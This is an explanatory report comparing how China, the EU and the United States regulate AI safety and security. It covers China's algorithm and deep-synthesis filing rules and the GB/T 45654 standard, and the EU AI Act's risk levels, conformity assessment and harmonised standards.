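# Management regimes for AI safety and security: standards, oversight bodies and regulatory tools in China, the EU and the United States

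## The parts of a regime for managing AI risk

A management regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of standards, oversight bodies and regulatory tools through which a state controls the risks of AI systems. China, the European Union and the United States have each built one. They differ in which systems they cover, who tests those systems and whether any official can stop a company from releasing a model.

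China has had binding rules on algorithms since 2022 but has no general AI law. Its regulators write separate rules for each technology as it spreads. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, an overview in a directory of law firms, calls this approach "small-incision" legislation. The EU has a single product-safety law for AI, while the United States combines voluntary federal testing with state laws.

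### One word for safety and security

The central word in the Chinese rules is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm caused by systems, from security, which concerns people who attack or misuse them. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to China's main standard for chatbots, makes the same distinction and classes some of the risks listed in the standard as safety risks and others as security risks.

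Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security". The Chinese drafters of that standard, GB/T 45654-2025, used "basic security requirements" in their English title. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly uses "safety" in its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), because it judged that the drafters were concerned more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with deliberate sabotage. A workable convention is to use "safety" in general and "security" where a text concerns attacks or national security.

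The choice affects what a reader expects to find. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that the double meaning blurs the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad with the cybersecurity of models and with "content security", which covers politically sensitive speech. China's 2023 rules for chatbots and other public generative AI show this mixture. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English text, obliges providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and to keep out content that incites subversion, and it also covers discrimination, privacy and the accuracy of answers.

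*How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This is a fair objection to the political content rules in GB/T 45654, but it applies less to the parts that require providers to inspect models for backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger) and to get people's consent before training on their personal information. The meaning of a pass on an *anquan* test therefore depends on which risks the test covers.

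### Standards, oversight bodies and tools

Standards define safety in terms a tester can measure. Under GB/T 45654, a provider samples each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90 percent of the finished model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks in the standard's appendix. The count uses the model's answers before any other processing.

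The companies that must pass the tests also help to write them, which gives them a say in how hard the tests are. The organisations that drafted GB/T 45654 include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside state institutes and universities. This is normal practice in standard-setting, and China's Standardization Law calls for drafting committees with broad representation.

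Oversight bodies check whether companies meet the standards. Some are regulators with legal powers. Under Article 19 of China's 2023 measures, providers must explain the sources of their training data, their labelling rules and their algorithms to inspectors. Others are testing institutes, which evaluate models but usually cannot block them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers under voluntary agreements. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, in which the people who know how to test advanced models tend to lack the power to act on the results, and the agencies with that power cannot run the tests.

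Tools are the means by which a state compels companies to act. Several of them apply before launch. *Filing* (备案) is registration with a regulator. Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires a provider whose service can sway public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm. Asia Society calls the filing system the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI in China. *Licensing* goes further and forbids an activity to anyone without a permit. China has no general licence for AI. A model law from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes one for high-risk activities, but it has no legal force. *Testing* examines what a system does, as when a provider puts questions to a chatbot and counts the answers that contain a listed risk. An *audit* can also examine records, code and procedures. GB/T 45654 requires regular audits of a provider's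 development frameworks and code for vulnerabilities. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer does this work.

Once a service is running, the state can require *labelling*. Since 1 September 2025 Chinese providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated material and hidden identifiers in the file's metadata, and platforms must check for those identifiers. *Incident reporting* obliges a company to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Article 14 of the 2023 measures includes a narrow form of this duty. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the regulator. *Recall* takes a product off the market, which for software usually means suspension or a takedown. In the first phase of a national campaign in 2025, the authorities took down more than 3,500 AI products, including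 apps and agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), according to a tracker by the law firm HSF Kramer. Officials cannot recall a model with open weights (trained parameters that anyone can download) in the same way, because other people already have copies.

*Fines* and *liability* apply after a breach or a harm. The 2023 measures contain no scale of fines. Article 21 refers regulators to the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes, so a provider that mishandles personal data faces the penalties in the personal information law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Liability lets an injured person sue. In what Legal 500 describes as China's first case about an AI "hallucination", a false statement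 that a model presents as fact, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that generative AI is a service, not a product, and that a provider is liable only if it is at fault, so a false answer alone is not enough.

### Two levels of management

One of the two activities called "risk management" takes place inside a company, which identifies risks, assesses them, treats them, monitors the results and corrects what failed. GB/T 45654 sets out most of this cycle for a chatbot. The provider starts from the 31 listed risks and assesses them with sampling and a bank of questions chosen to provoke bad answers. It treats them by filtering the training data and fine-tuning the model on examples that annotators have prepared for safety. It monitors the results by repeating the tests after every update. As a correction, the provider must discard a whole batch of annotated data if a sample from it contains illegal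 content.

The other activity is the state's management of companies. Officials decide which companies must run such a cycle, demand evidence of it, inspect, and punish, but they do not tune the model themselves. The ethics review rules that took effect in March 2026 connect the two levels. The state orders organisations that develop AI to set up internal ethics committees, and it sends three categories of high-risk research to outside experts for a further review.

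Evidence about one level is weak evidence about the other. A company can run a careful internal process in a country where no regulator could stop it from abandoning that process. It can also complete a filing for a model that is dangerous in a way the 31 risks don't cover. The distinction matters especially for management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which describe how an organisation should run its processes but do not certify that a product is safe.

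### Which Chinese norms bind

The norms China uses to govern AI differ widely in force, though news reports often call them all "regulations". The table lists them from highest rank to lowest, with the three kinds of technical document at the bottom. The State Council is China's cabinet.

| Norm | Issuer | Example | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, with a new Article 20 on AI | Yes |
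| Administrative regulation | State Council | Regulation on Network Data Security Management | Yes |
| Ministry rule | One or more ministries or agencies | The 2023 measures on generative AI | Yes, within limits set by higher norms |
| Policy document | State Council or ministries | "AI+" Opinions, August 2025 | No; it directs officials |
| GB standard | State standards authorities | GB 45438-2025 on labelling | Yes |
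| GB/T standard | State standards authorities | GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI | No, but regulators use it |
| TC260 practice guide | The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260 | Emergency response guide for generative AI services | No |

The Legislation Law sets the order of the top three. Article 99, in the English text of China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), places laws above administrative regulations and administrative regulations above rules. Under Article 91, a ministry may not increase anyone's obligations or its own powers without a basis in a law or a State Council act. The 2023 AI measures therefore open with a list of the statutes they rest on.

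China's highest-ranking legal provision on AI, the new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, is also one of the least detailed. In force since 1 January 2026, it commits the state to support AI research and to improve ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, notes that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion. Article 20 gives companies no detailed duties. Those are mostly in ministry rules, which have equal authority whichever agency issues them. If two rules conflict, the State Council decides. Article 92 of the Legislation Law calls for a State Council regulation or a joint rule on matters that fall to several departments, so seven agencies issued the 2023 measures on generative AI together.

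A separate statute governs standards. Under Article 2 of AppInChina's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies must implement mandatory standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. Nobody may sell or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. Recommended standards can still acquire legal force, because a company must announce which standards it follows and is civilly liable if its products do not meet them. Regulators also use recommended standards as a benchmark, and GB/T 45654 states that it supports filing and testing. CSET doubts how far anyone can enforce that standard's stricter provisions while Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

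A technical document can also develop into a formal standard. GB/T 45654 grew out of one that TC260 published in February 2024. A draft standard followed that May, and the authorities issued the final version on 25 April 2025, to take effect on 1 November. Non-binding TC260 texts are therefore worth reading as possible early drafts of tests that companies will later face. The full text of GB/T 45654 appeared on TC260's website only on 30 June. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* describes such delays, which sometimes last months, as a step backward in transparency.

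### Who does what in China

China has no single AI regulator, though some of its scholars have proposed one. The main bodies are these:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online AI services, writes most of the AI rules and runs the filing system.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and shares in writing standards and ethics rules.
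- The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, handles AI-enabled fraud, deepfake offences and cybercrime.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) polices competition and consumer protection, including false claims about AI products.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research and innovation policy.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, steers investment in AI and computing infrastructure.
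- TC260 drafts most of the AI safety standards; Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body.
- State-backed technical bodies, among them the research academy CAICT, the emergency-response centre CNCERT/CC and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, supply expertise in testing and standards.

The CAC's place in the system helps explain why political content is so prominent in rules on *anquan*. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and Asia Society concludes that this ties AI regulation directly to information control. Agencies often act together. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the CAC issued the April 2026 regulation on AI companions with four other agencies.

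The technical bodies have begun to look at dangers beyond content. One state-linked think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Such findings have no legal effect on their own. According to Asia Society, in mid-2026 Beijing still had no body with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

### What sets the regimes apart

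Regimes that use similar tools can still cover very different systems, depending on how they answer four questions. One is what triggers control. Under China's 2023 measures, the trigger is a service's influence on public opinion. Its rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, require a safety assessment when a service passes a threshold such as one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Laws on advanced models often use the number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP. A highly capable model with few users may therefore escape the Chinese triggers, while a popular companion app may fall well below any training threshold.

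Responsibility for testing is separate from the power to stop a release. Under the Chinese standard GB/T 45654, the provider does most of the testing, though regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods. China's CAC can withhold clearance from a public chatbot, whereas CAISI does not control whether an American model goes on sale.

The remaining question is whether a regime covers a model's use inside the company that built it. Article 2 of China's 2023 measures exempts organisations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. Under those measures alone, a company could use its most capable model for its own coding and research for months without filing anything. The ethics-review rules do cover research and development.

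## 2017 to early 2023: China registers algorithms and regulates synthetic media

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It was chiefly an industrial plan, but it included a timetable for regulation: ethical norms and regulations for some areas of AI by 2020, a first system of AI laws and the ability to assess and control the safety of AI systems by 2025, and a more complete body of laws and norms by 2030. As a policy document, it placed no duties on companies.

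Development ran well ahead of regulation at first. Carnegie Endowment calls these years the "Go-Go Era" and describes a mix of state planning, heavy investment and minimal regulation. The legal base for later AI rules came from three general laws about networks and data:

- The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, obliges network operators to stop the spread of illegal information on their services, keep records of it and report it.
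- The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, grades data by its importance to the state and requires risk assessments from organisations that handle important data.
- The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers automated decisions about individuals. Companies may not use them to impose unreasonable differences in price, and must offer marketing that does not rely on a person's characteristics.

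The CAC's first two sets of AI rules both cite all three statutes as their basis in Article 1 (China Law Translate, *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services*, 2022; Digital Policy Alert, *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*). The algorithm rules also repeat the statutory ban on unreasonable price differences in much the same words.

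### What regulators feared

The earliest concern was about algorithms that select what people read. In September 2017 the website of the party newspaper *People's Daily* ran a series of commentaries criticizing Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm instead of editors to choose stories. Such a feed could spread material the party did not want spread, and it weakened the party's control over which news came first.

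Shoppers also accused platforms of charging loyal customers more than new ones, a practice nicknamed "big-data killing of regulars" in Chinese. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery riders were running red lights to meet times set by the platforms' dispatch software. Synthetic media became a popular issue in 2019, when the app Zao let users put their faces on film actors using a single photograph. Users objected to the rights the app claimed over their pictures. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) counts face-swap apps and investigative journalism among the influences on the rules that followed.

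The resulting rules combined information control and consumer protection in one text. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, judged that the algorithm regulation was largely about the spread of information but also included provisions on monopoly and working conditions.

### The algorithm recommendation provisions

The CAC published a draft of the algorithmic recommendation provisions on 27 August 2021. Four agencies issued the final version on 31 December, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. The draft had named only the CAC as administrator. According to the summary of changes in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the final version added MIIT, the police and the market regulator, which gave all three a formal part in enforcement.

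The provisions use "recommendation" in a broad sense. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law-firm overview by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lists five types of algorithm: those that generate content, push personalised items, rank and select, search and filter, or make dispatch decisions. The provisions cover short-video feeds, search results, shopping sites and delivery platforms.

The filing duty applies only to providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase the provisions do not define. A 2018 rule on security assessments had used it for forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and other channels through which people express opinions or could be moved to act together. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the duty applies to all public-facing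 AI services in China, including foreign ones. The vague wording lets the CAC extend the duty without new legislation and leaves companies unsure where it stops.

Under Article 24, a provider must file within ten working days of starting the service, giving its name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. It has ten working days to report a change and twenty to cancel the filing after the service ends. Under Article 25, the authorities have thirty working days to register a complete submission and issue a number, or to refuse an incomplete one and give reasons. A separate article requires a security assessment.

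On paper, this procedure was not a licence. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor, argues in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the ten-day deadline suggests the drafters intended simple registration after launch. But Pi and colleagues classify the whole filing system as pre-market approval and report that a company without a filing number may be unable to launch. Their description fits the later system better than it fits the 2022 text.

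Article 17 requires providers to offer either recommendations that ignore a user's characteristics or a convenient way to turn the recommendation service off, and to let users delete the tags attached to them. Opting out does not remove the platform's decisions about what everyone sees. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) points out, in its discussion of copyright, that a user who opts out still gets a general algorithm that holds back infringing content. Other articles require a mode for minors, services suited to the elderly, and better algorithms for allocating orders, pay and working hours on delivery platforms.

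Where no higher law applies, Article 31 starts with the same warnings and correction orders as the later 2023 measures. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, regulators can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). For a large platform, the suspension is a greater threat than the fine. A breach that also involves personal data can bring much larger fines, because the Personal Information Protection Law allows up to 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

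### The deep synthesis provisions

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for what is usually called synthetic media. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* summarises the definition as technology that uses generative or synthetic algorithms, such as deep learning and virtual reality, to produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The CAC released a draft on 28 January 2022 and issued the final text with MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security on 25 November. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023.

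The provisions' main structural change was to regulate *technical supporters*, which supply the underlying technology to other businesses, as well as providers, which offer services to users. Both must file if they meet the public-opinion test. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model twice, as the provider of a consumer app and as technical supporter for corporate clients. The state could now trace a face-swapping app back to the company whose model it used.

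Providers have the longest list of duties. They must verify users' real identities, review what users enter and what the system produces, and keep logs. If someone uses the service to spread false information, the provider must refute the rumour and report it. In the legal database CYRILLA's English text, Article 17 requires a prominent label on output that could confuse the public, such as simulated conversation and imitated voices. China did not issue detailed labelling standards until 2025.

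According to China Justice Observer, both providers and technical supporters must carry out a safety assessment if they offer tools that generate or edit faces or voices. Article 15 lets them do the assessment themselves or hire a professional body, so it need not be independent. They must also tell users to inform anyone whose face or voice they edit and to obtain that person's separate consent.

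Users may not make or spread fake news with these services, and nobody may remove the labels. The fake news provision also requires anyone who reposts synthetic news to take it from state-approved sources, which shows the political side of the rules.

The deep synthesis provisions set no fines of their own and refer to other laws for penalties. Regulators that find a serious security risk can order a company to suspend new registrations or updates. Under Article 13, app stores must check a deep synthesis app's filing and safety assessment, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

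### Who has filed, and what the public can see

The filing website opened on 1 March 2022, and that August the CAC published the first thirty entries, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Filings for synthetic media soon outnumbered those for recommendation algorithms. A list of deep synthesis filings released in August 2024 had 487 new entries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*.

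The CAC publishes these lists as Word documents without a search function, so anyone who wants a total must compile it. Two teams have done so:

| | Trivium China | Pi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | November 2025 |
| What it counts | Deep synthesis filings (3,234) and the separate generative AI list (505) | Entries in the algorithm register |
| Total entries | 3,739 | 5,822 |
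| Registered names | 2,353 companies | 3,787 entities |
| Most entries | Alibaba and Ant, 66 | Tencent, 33 |

The totals are not directly comparable. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* left out recommendation algorithms and combined the filings of each group's subsidiaries, which probably explains why Alibaba leads its ranking but is missing from the top five in the later count. Trivium also estimated that state-affiliated bodies held about 22 percent of its entries, although it checked only a sample of the company data. By the CAC's count, the separate list for generative AI services had passed 700 products by the end of 2025 (China Daily, *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China*).

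The register gives a good picture of the industry as a whole but much less information about what any one system can do. Pi and colleagues found that 76 percent of entities had filed only one algorithm and that nearly 88 percent of entries concerned generative AI. DeepSeek had two entries in their count, the first in June 2024, seven months before its model became world news. Nothing in the published fields would have distinguished the company from thousands of others.

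Individual entries contain little detail. Sheehan and Du looked at the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, China's main microblogging site. According to the filing, the algorithm adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the sum by a coefficient for user interaction. An outsider could have guessed this. The filing omits the weights and doesn't explain when staff intervene by hand, which are the details that matter most to anyone worried about manipulation of the list.

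### Whether the register gives the state insight

The public entry is only part of what a company submits. Sheehan and Du found from screenshots in the register's user manual that providers must name each training dataset and its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Providers must also upload the self-assessment, which the public cannot see. Pi and colleagues describe separate self-assessment templates for seven categories of algorithm. The templates for recommendation algorithms focus on bias and manipulation, and those for generative AI focus on national security and harmful content. Regulators do not appear to receive the code, so the evidence does not support reports in 2022 that the register gave the state direct access to companies' algorithms.

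It is less clear that officials can use this material. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their systems to the CAC. Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the original algorithm filing told Bit Wise in 2024 that it was relatively easy and largely a formality, though they sometimes contradicted each other on details. Pi and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not observe how regulators verify submissions or whether they have enough staff to do so.

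The register has been more obviously useful as a way to influence companies. Some app stores now require a filing number before they list an app. Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to one million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the highest fine for failing to file under the 2022 provisions. In September 2025 the CAC published ten model enforcement cases, one of which concerned the safety assessment for deep synthesis (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*). These uses depend on whether a company has filed or been assessed, and don't require officials to understand the algorithm.

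In late 2024, the CAC and other agencies began a national campaign against feeds that trap users in a narrow range of content, manipulated hot-topic lists, harm to gig workers and price discrimination, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The 2022 provisions had already addressed all four problems, so the campaign suggests that nearly three years of filing had not stopped them. Without earlier measurements, nobody can tell whether they had become less common.

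Defenders of the register can reply that it was meant to build understanding gradually. Sheehan and Du argue that before 2022 Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know", and that the CAC could use even a skeletal record to work out where to ask for more. They compare it to China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which outsiders dismissed as futile until the state had learned enough to tighten them. Pi and colleagues use the term "regulatory scaffolding" for a similar idea, and the register's history supports them. The CAC built the system for recommendation feeds, extended it to synthetic media within a year and to chatbots in 2023, and later attached labelling duties to it. Each time it could reuse the same website, forms and legal test.

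That is good evidence of administrative capacity, the ability to identify companies and quickly impose new duties on them. It is weaker evidence of technical capacity, and the treatment of chatbots suggests that this capacity was limited. The CAC kept the old filing for chatbots but added a second procedure in which officials or their contractors test the model directly. It would have had less reason to do so if written filings had given it enough information.

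OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the three agencies issued the deep synthesis provisions, created pressure for new rules. The provisions already covered software that simulates human conversation, but they mainly required labels, identity checks and a filing. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules specifically for generative AI.

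## 2021 to 2024: The EU writes a product-safety law, and ISO a management standard

In April 2021, four months before the CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms, the European Commission proposed a single law for AI in every sector. The proposal borrowed the EU's method for regulating toys, machinery and medical devices. EU law sets the safety requirements that products must meet. The manufacturer shows that its product complies, attaches a CE mark and can then sell it throughout the EU. Authorities mostly act after products go on sale, by checking them and ordering companies to withdraw dangerous ones.

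The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the Artificial Intelligence Act on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement that December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere had mostly kept to ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

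Product-safety law suits AI in some respects. The manufacturer knows most about how it built the system, the rules apply before anyone is harmed, and officials don't have to approve every product. The law fits less well when the harm is not physical. It is clear whether a machine guard keeps a hand away from the blade, but people disagree about what counts as fair treatment of a job applicant. The Act covers both kinds of harm because it protects health and safety as well as fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination.

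### Four levels of risk

The Act mostly attaches duties to the use of an AI system, not to the technique behind it. The Commission describes four levels:

| Level | What the Act does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Bans the practice | Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment of people |
| High risk | Allows sale if the system meets a list of requirements | Software that screens job applicants |
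| Transparency risk | Requires disclosure | A customer-service chatbot, whose users must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal risk | Adds no specific duties | A spam filter |

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside check under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, as much medical software does. Or it may serve a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, policing, migration, justice and essential services such as credit. The employment entry includes tools that filter job applications.

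Annex III has an exemption for systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. A company that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate things like performance at work. Software that ranks job applicants does this, so it remains high-risk.

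### A job-screening tool under the Act

If a company sells software that reads CVs, scores applicants and passes the best to a recruiter, the company is the *provider* and the employer is the *deployer*. Most duties fall on the provider. After a postponement in 2026, these duties will apply to this kind of software from 2 December 2027.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the product's whole life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse. It then adopts measures against them, and revises the analysis as data comes back from customers. For a CV tool, the risks include low scores for women because most past hires were men, and recruiters who never read the applications below the cut-off. The provider must first design risks out as far as is technically feasible, then control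 what remains, and rely on instructions and training only as a last resort. It must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and judge the remaining risk "acceptable", a term the Act does not define.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. One employer's hiring records would be a poor basis for a tool sold across Europe. The provider must also look for bias, which may require data on applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities that EU privacy law normally restricts. The Act permits the use of such data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, no other party has access, and the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this permission to deployers and to systems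 outside the high-risk level.

Before the sale, the provider compiles technical documentation on the tool's design, data and test results, and must keep this documentation for ten years. The tool must log events automatically so that someone can later trace how it handled a particular application. The provider and the employer each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Under Article 14, the provider must build the tool so that a recruiter can understand its limits, disregard or reverse a score, and stop the system. The article mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A recruiter who has twenty minutes to review 400 applications will probably not reverse any scores, despite having the power to do so. The employer therefore has a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must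 also tell applicants that it is using the system.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. For a CV tool, it is hard to decide what those figures should measure. A tool trained to predict which applicants past recruiters would have chosen can be very accurate and still reproduce their prejudices.

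In addition to the product requirements in Articles 10 to 15, Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system, set out in written policies and procedures. Its thirteen elements include design control, testing, data management, the Article 9 process, incident reporting and clear responsibilities for managers and staff. A small firm may implement these in proportion to its size.

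The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the tool meets the law. It signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. The public entry includes the tool's purpose, its instructions for use and a short description of its inputs and logic. Like the entries in China's algorithm register, it will let outsiders see which companies sell which tools, but probably not how well the tools work.

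Once the tool is in use, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance. It must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a finding that the tool systematically rejects older applicants could qualify. National authorities can demand the documentation, test the system and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. Fines reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties, and €35 million or 7 percent for banned practices, whichever is higher in each case.

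### When the provider may check itself

The provider of the CV tool assesses its own product, and no outsider sees the technical documentation unless an authority later asks for it. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to check that the product meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and verifies that the way it designed and monitors the product matches that documentation.

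Other systems need a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The rules are in the European Commission's *Article 43*, as amended in 2026:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit or policing | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied the official European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
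| Biometric system where those standards are missing, restricted or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where an outside check applies | The market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| AI in a product under a law in Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

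Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system, monitors it and reviews the technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data and run its own tests. If other means are insufficient, it can also demand access to the trained model. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

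Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows official standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if the standards also cover all the AI requirements. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added that a product does not need an outside check merely because it contains an AI safety component.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, which matters for systems that continue to learn. The seller of a CV tool that adjusts its scoring based on recruiters' feedback could describe the adjustments in advance and avoid a new assessment each time.

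Legislators set a lighter check for software that affects people's jobs or their treatment by the police than for a medical device because existing certifiers had experience with product safety but not with discrimination. The Act's preamble limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". But a provider has an interest in passing its own product, and an authority can investigate only the problems it hears about. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, after considering how well self-checks work and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

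### How standards give the duties their content

An engineer cannot test for "sufficiently representative" data or "appropriate" accuracy without a method and, usually, a number. In EU product law, these methods and numbers come from *harmonised standards*. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, which are private associations of national standards bodies, to write a standard. Their committees, in which industry experts are prominent, draft the text, and the national bodies vote on it. The Commission then checks the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law.

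The Commission sent its request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. By June 2025 the joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC had published 15 AI standards, 12 of them taken from the international bodies ISO and IEC, according to the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a Chinese-led survey of AI standards.

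Critics object that technical committees end up deciding questions of value, such as what counts as fair in the CV tool. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and by the employer's criteria 400 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified. A tool that makes no mistakes forwards 400 men and 200 women, so it selects men at twice the rate of women. A second tool that must fill the same 600 places but select men and women at the same rate forwards 300 of each, which means rejecting 100 qualified men and forwarding 100 unqualified women. The first tool passes a standard that measures fairness by error rates but fails one that measures it by selection rates, and the second does the reverse. Engineering skill cannot settle which standard to write, and the one based on selection rates may be better if the employer's criteria undervalue women's experience.

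Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, suggested that the real rule-making would take place in standardisation. They doubted that standards bodies had the expertise in fundamental rights to do it. Unlike companies, few charities or trade unions can pay staff to attend years of committee meetings. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, warned that committees that avoid taking sides may write standards so open that each developer decides what fairness requires. They proposed that standards instead require testing and public reporting, so that the people legally responsible for a decision have the information to make it.

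Defenders of the system reply that Parliament could not have written test methods for every kind of product, and would have had to rewrite them every year. They add that the standards are voluntary, and that the Commission can refuse to cite a poor one or issue its own specifications if the committees fail to deliver. The presumption of conformity can also be rebutted, and anti-discrimination law applies to the employer whatever the standard contains. Access has improved too, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards.

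These replies are convincing on questions of measurement, such as how to test a system's resistance to attack, but less so on how much unequal treatment is acceptable. A small company will rarely pay lawyers to defend its own method when the official one brings a presumption of compliance, so the committee's choice will often be final in practice.

### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

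The 2021 proposal based its rules on a system's intended purpose, but a model like GPT-4 can be used for many purposes, such as drafting letters, writing code or screening CVs. The final Act therefore has a separate chapter on *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products.

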